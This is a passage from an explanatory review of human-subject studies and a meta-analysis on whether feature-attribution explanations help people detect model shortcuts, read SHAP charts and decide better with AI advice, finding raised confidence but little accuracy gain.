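The table compares heatmaps for pictures with the hospital tag to an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method should score high for the faulty network and low for the normal one.

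| Method | Bone age, faulty network | Bone age, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag whether or not the network used it, and on the dog pictures the plain gradient marked it slightly more in the normal network. A developer who relied on these heatmaps would often raise a false alarm. No method reliably showed that the network depended on the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues also mention a hip-fracture model that had learned to use the type of x-ray scanner. This is probably just as hard to see in a heatmap, because the scanner type need not leave a mark in any one place.

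Developers who don't know about the tag may never look at a picture that has one. The researchers therefore compared the two networks' heatmaps on pictures without the tag. If a method could warn of the fault, they expected its maps to differ between the networks. For plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale, yet they conclude that the methods gave no sign of the shortcut. The similarity figures alone don't establish this, but I think they are right, because a developer has only one of the two networks, and a difference between two noisy maps doesn't point to a missing hospital tag.

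The human part of the study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some had heard about possible shortcuts beforehand. The table gives the median ratings of the faulty model.

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
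| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that a person names, such as stripes. Warned participants who saw its scores were the only group that rejected the faulty model. The unwarned control group gave the faulty model the same median rating as the normal one, so the predictions alone did not reveal the fault. Unwarned people who saw heatmaps rated the faulty model 3, the middle of the scale and one point lower than the control group's rating, a difference the paper marks as statistically significant. The heatmaps seem to have made people uneasy without showing them what was wrong.

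Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attributions to confirm a suspected shortcut, as long as it is visible, by computing heatmaps for the shortcut's class on pictures that contain it. Someone who already suspects the hospital tag can test it more directly, as the researchers did, by pasting the tag onto other pictures and counting how often the answer changes. Attributions would be more valuable for suggesting what to paste, but this experiment found little evidence that they can do that.

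Both studies tested convolutional networks that classify images. According to the 2020 study, people may have relied on the predicted labels because they could recognise many of the dogs. The results may differ for text, where a highlighted word such as "Posting" is easier to interpret than a patch of an x-ray.

### Misread charts

People can also fail to find a fault because they misunderstand the scores. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Although the tools were made for data scientists, the participants trusted them too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

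Better charts might help. The SHAP software offers several kinds:

- A bar chart gives each feature a bar that points one way if the feature raised the prediction and the other way if it lowered it.
- A waterfall plot lays the same bars end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction being explained, which shows that the scores add up.
- A force plot puts all the bars on one line, with the positive and negative contributions pushing against each other.

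Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared the three chart types in two experiments with 546 participants in total, all recruited online and required to have degree-level education. Participants saw explanations of a model's price predictions for two houses in Boston, each with a different type of chart, and answered nine questions per chart. The questions covered which features mattered most, whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and the combined effect of several features.

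The waterfall plot was no better than the bar chart overall, even for questions about combined effects, which it was designed to show clearly. It had a small advantage only when it was the second chart a person saw. The force plot was worse in the first experiment, mainly for people who saw it first. For the second experiment, the researchers made the waterfall plot read from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right. Neither change clearly improved people's answers, although the force plot's disadvantage was less clear in that experiment.

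Accuracy differed much less between charts than between types of question. According to the fitted statistical model for the first experiment, a typical person using a bar chart answered about 87% of the basic questions correctly, but only 44% of the questions about direction and 49% of those about combined effects. Two questions with very low scores contributed to the lower percentages. In the combined data, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

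Collaris and colleagues tentatively conclude that plain bar charts are preferable because they are simpler and work about as well. That is reasonable advice for choosing among these charts, but the experiment tested whether people could read the scores, not whether they made better decisions with them. A person could read a bar chart correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

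### Advice on images

Most people who see attributions outside a laboratory receive them as advice. A system gives its answer for a case, shows which features mattered, and leaves the decision to the person. Experiments on this kind of advice measure people's confidence, how often they agree with the system, and how many correct decisions they make. Confidence and agreement can rise while the number of correct decisions stays the same or falls.

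Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to decide whether an image classifier's label was correct. Half worked with everyday pictures from ImageNet and half with 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence, along with a short definition of the label and three random examples of it. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of the following:

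- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the classifier's confidence;
- a heatmap of whatever object stands out in the picture, made by a program that ignores the classifier;
- the three training pictures with the same label that the classifier's internal features rated as most similar.

| Additional help | Everyday pictures, % correct | Dogs, % correct |
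|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On everyday pictures, the nearest training pictures were significantly better than Grad-CAM. No heatmap was significantly better than the others, including the one that ignored the classifier.

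When people judged whether a classifier had labelled dog breeds correctly, those who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or the nearest training pictures did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation. Two-thirds of the pictures had a wrong label, because the researchers included many ordinary mistakes and many adversarial pictures, altered imperceptibly to fool the classifier. Answering "wrong" every time would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any of the dog groups. People accepted too many wrong labels, and explanations tended to make them accept more. A heatmap over a dog's body looks equally reasonable for two similar breeds, and the nearest training pictures often showed a breed that a layperson could not distinguish from the real one.

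The results are different for unaltered photographs. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted those results to match how often the classifier is right in practice. On dogs, people shown the nearest training pictures then reached 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the classifier alone, whose label was accepted whenever its confidence was high enough. People shown heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone, but so did people shown only the confidence score. The paper's abstract attributes this loss to the heatmaps, but much of it came from letting laypeople overrule a classifier that was better than they were at identifying dogs.

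On everyday photographs, the classifier alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw its confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8%. A heatmap that ignored the classifier helped about as much as the others, so the benefit probably came from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from information about the model.

Eleven machine learning researchers repeated the task on everyday pictures. The six who saw the nearest training pictures were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0%. Heatmaps evidently weren't especially useful even to experts, but the groups were tiny and no group did the task without an explanation.

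#### Automatic scores and human results

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether popular automatic scores for heatmaps predict people's accuracy. One score is based on whether the heatmap's brightest point is inside a box that a person drew around the object. The others measure how much the heatmap overlaps with that box. For Grad-CAM on everyday pictures, the correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22, so the best score explained about 5% of the variation between pictures. In every other comparison, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

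These scores reward a heatmap for marking the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The researchers computed the correlations only on pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the correlations can't show whether a good heatmap helps people catch the classifier's mistakes. Still, it would be hard to justify using these scores to choose a method for human users. Colin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a deletion score when people had to predict the model's behaviour.

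### Fraud, credit and health risks

Companies that use attributions mostly work with tables of data. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values on this kind of data, each with a different way of replacing missing features. They trained a separate network to approximate each version quickly, so that differences between the explanations would come from the definitions and not the software.

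Participants reviewed cases from five datasets, on health risks in pregnancy, credit applications, income, home-equity loans, and card payments from a company's real fraud-detection system. They saw a risk score from a logistic regression or a model made of decision trees, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, and short sentences based on those values, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Each person also reviewed some cases without an explanation. The analysis of the 3,735 reviews adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the person's experience.

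The results for each outcome are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and 1.5 means that the odds were 50% higher:

- **Correct decisions.** The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 compared with no explanation, and none was significantly different from 1.
- **Confidence.** All eight ratios were above 1, up to 1.58. The increase was clearest for versions that replaced missing features with average values, with values likely given the other features, or with values from cases that received a different prediction.
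- **Clarity.** People found some versions clearer than others. The clearest version replaced each missing feature independently with values from the data.

The paper concludes that explanations raised confidence without improving decisions. The evidence that confidence rose is good for several of the versions, but the evidence that accuracy did not improve is weaker than the conclusion suggests. For the version with the highest odds ratio, 1.19, the margin of error runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people made 80% of decisions correctly without an explanation (an invented figure), they would make anywhere from about 76% to 87% correctly with one.

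Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call higher confidence with unchanged accuracy a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. But they do not analyse how often people agreed with the model, and people may have become surer of decisions they would have made anyway. People were much less likely to be right when the model's score was far from the truth, which could mean that they followed the model or that the same cases were hard for both.

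They also tested whether the standard automatic measures could predict which explanations people would find clear or feel confident with. None of the measures, which included deletion and insertion tests, stability, and how strongly the scores concentrate on a few features, was positively associated with either outcome. More concentrated scores went with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that people prefer short explanations. This may be partly because the display showed four features whichever version produced the scores. They did not test whether the measures predict correct decisions, and there was little to predict because accuracy did not detectably differ between the versions.

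Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, although two-thirds already knew about Shapley values, and four of the five datasets are public benchmarks. The study carefully tests people with technical knowledge on realistic reviews, but it is weaker evidence about experienced analysts at their own jobs. Its results still suggest caution about practitioners' reports to Moshkovitz and colleagues that explanations had helped them, since people can feel more confident without making better decisions.

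### The average effect across studies

Single studies of this size can easily miss a small benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Because the studies used different tasks, he expressed each result as a standardised difference,

d = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of people's accuracy,

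with a small correction for studies with few participants.

People who received the AI's answer and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked alone. Most of this improvement comes from the AI's answer. People who received both did 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received only the answer (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as it roughly did among the dog groups, 0.09 standard deviations is just under one percentage point.

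The benefit was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. Haag rated each study's risk from problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. The difference was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate was 0.07 and no longer significant at the usual threshold.

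The difference was 0.11 for feature attributions alone, which was significant. It was 0.07 for explanations that show similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These figures are compatible with one another, so they do not show that attributions are the best type. Haag does not give a separate figure for attributions in the low-risk studies, but the pattern across all explanations suggests it would be lower than 0.11.

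The average also hides differences between tasks. Chance does not explain about half of the variation between results, and most of that half came from five unusual results. Haag plausibly suggests that explanations help when their form fits the task, but he had no measure of fit to test this. Nor could he test whether the effect depends on the AI's accuracy, because the studies did not report it consistently enough. He included only classification tasks in which different people saw different conditions, and excluded studies where explanations came after the decision or where people had to predict the model's behaviour. His estimate therefore applies to advice given when people make a decision, not to what they might learn from explanations over months of use.

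### Following advice because it comes with reasons

Explanations can produce a small average benefit through over-reliance, where people follow the AI more without getting better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right.

The effect on accuracy then depends on the AI. Suppose that a decision has two options, a person makes an initial choice, and the AI disagrees. Exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right in a share q of such disagreements, each additional time that the person switches to the AI's answer changes the expected number of correct decisions by

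q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

An explanation can persuade people to switch to an AI's answer without helping them tell which answers to trust. Such an explanation can look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, depending on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a person choosing between two options is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI is then right in 79% of their disagreements, so each extra switch to its answer adds 0.59 correct decisions on average. If the AI is right only 50% of the time, it is right in 30% of the disagreements, and each extra switch reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.4 on average.

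Researchers can measure this by asking people to decide before they see the advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. About half also saw SHAP scores for the AI's answer. The AI had been 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the data so that it was right on only half of the cars. They counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to a correct one on the AI's advice, and how often they did the reverse.

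On average, participants made 0.6 helpful switches (from a wrong answer to a right one) and 1.0 harmful switches (the reverse), so they lost about 0.4 correct answers out of 12 by following the advice. People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. When the analysis controlled for these attitudes, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations both help people spot bad advice and make them more willing to defer to the AI.

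The evidence that the SHAP scores caused over-reliance is weak. The paper's correlations imply that people who saw the scores made about 0.3 more harmful switches and 0.1 more helpful ones than people who did not, and neither difference is statistically significant. The argument depends on how transparent people found the AI, which they rated in a questionnaire after the task. Someone who tends to trust machines might give high ratings and also switch more often, with or without an explanation. Perceived transparency had almost the same total association with harmful and helpful switches, which looks more like following the AI more often in general, although the paper stresses that trust and responsibility predicted only the harmful ones.

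Asking people for their own answer first may itself reduce over-reliance, because they have to think about the case before the machine influences them. Matschak and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard in real systems for this reason. An experiment that asks for an answer first could therefore underestimate how much people defer to a system that shows its answer and reasons immediately. Nguyen and colleagues showed people both immediately and analysed the classifier's correct and incorrect labels separately. That design is closer to ordinary use and shows whether people accept wrong answers, but it can't show whether a particular person would have been right without the advice.
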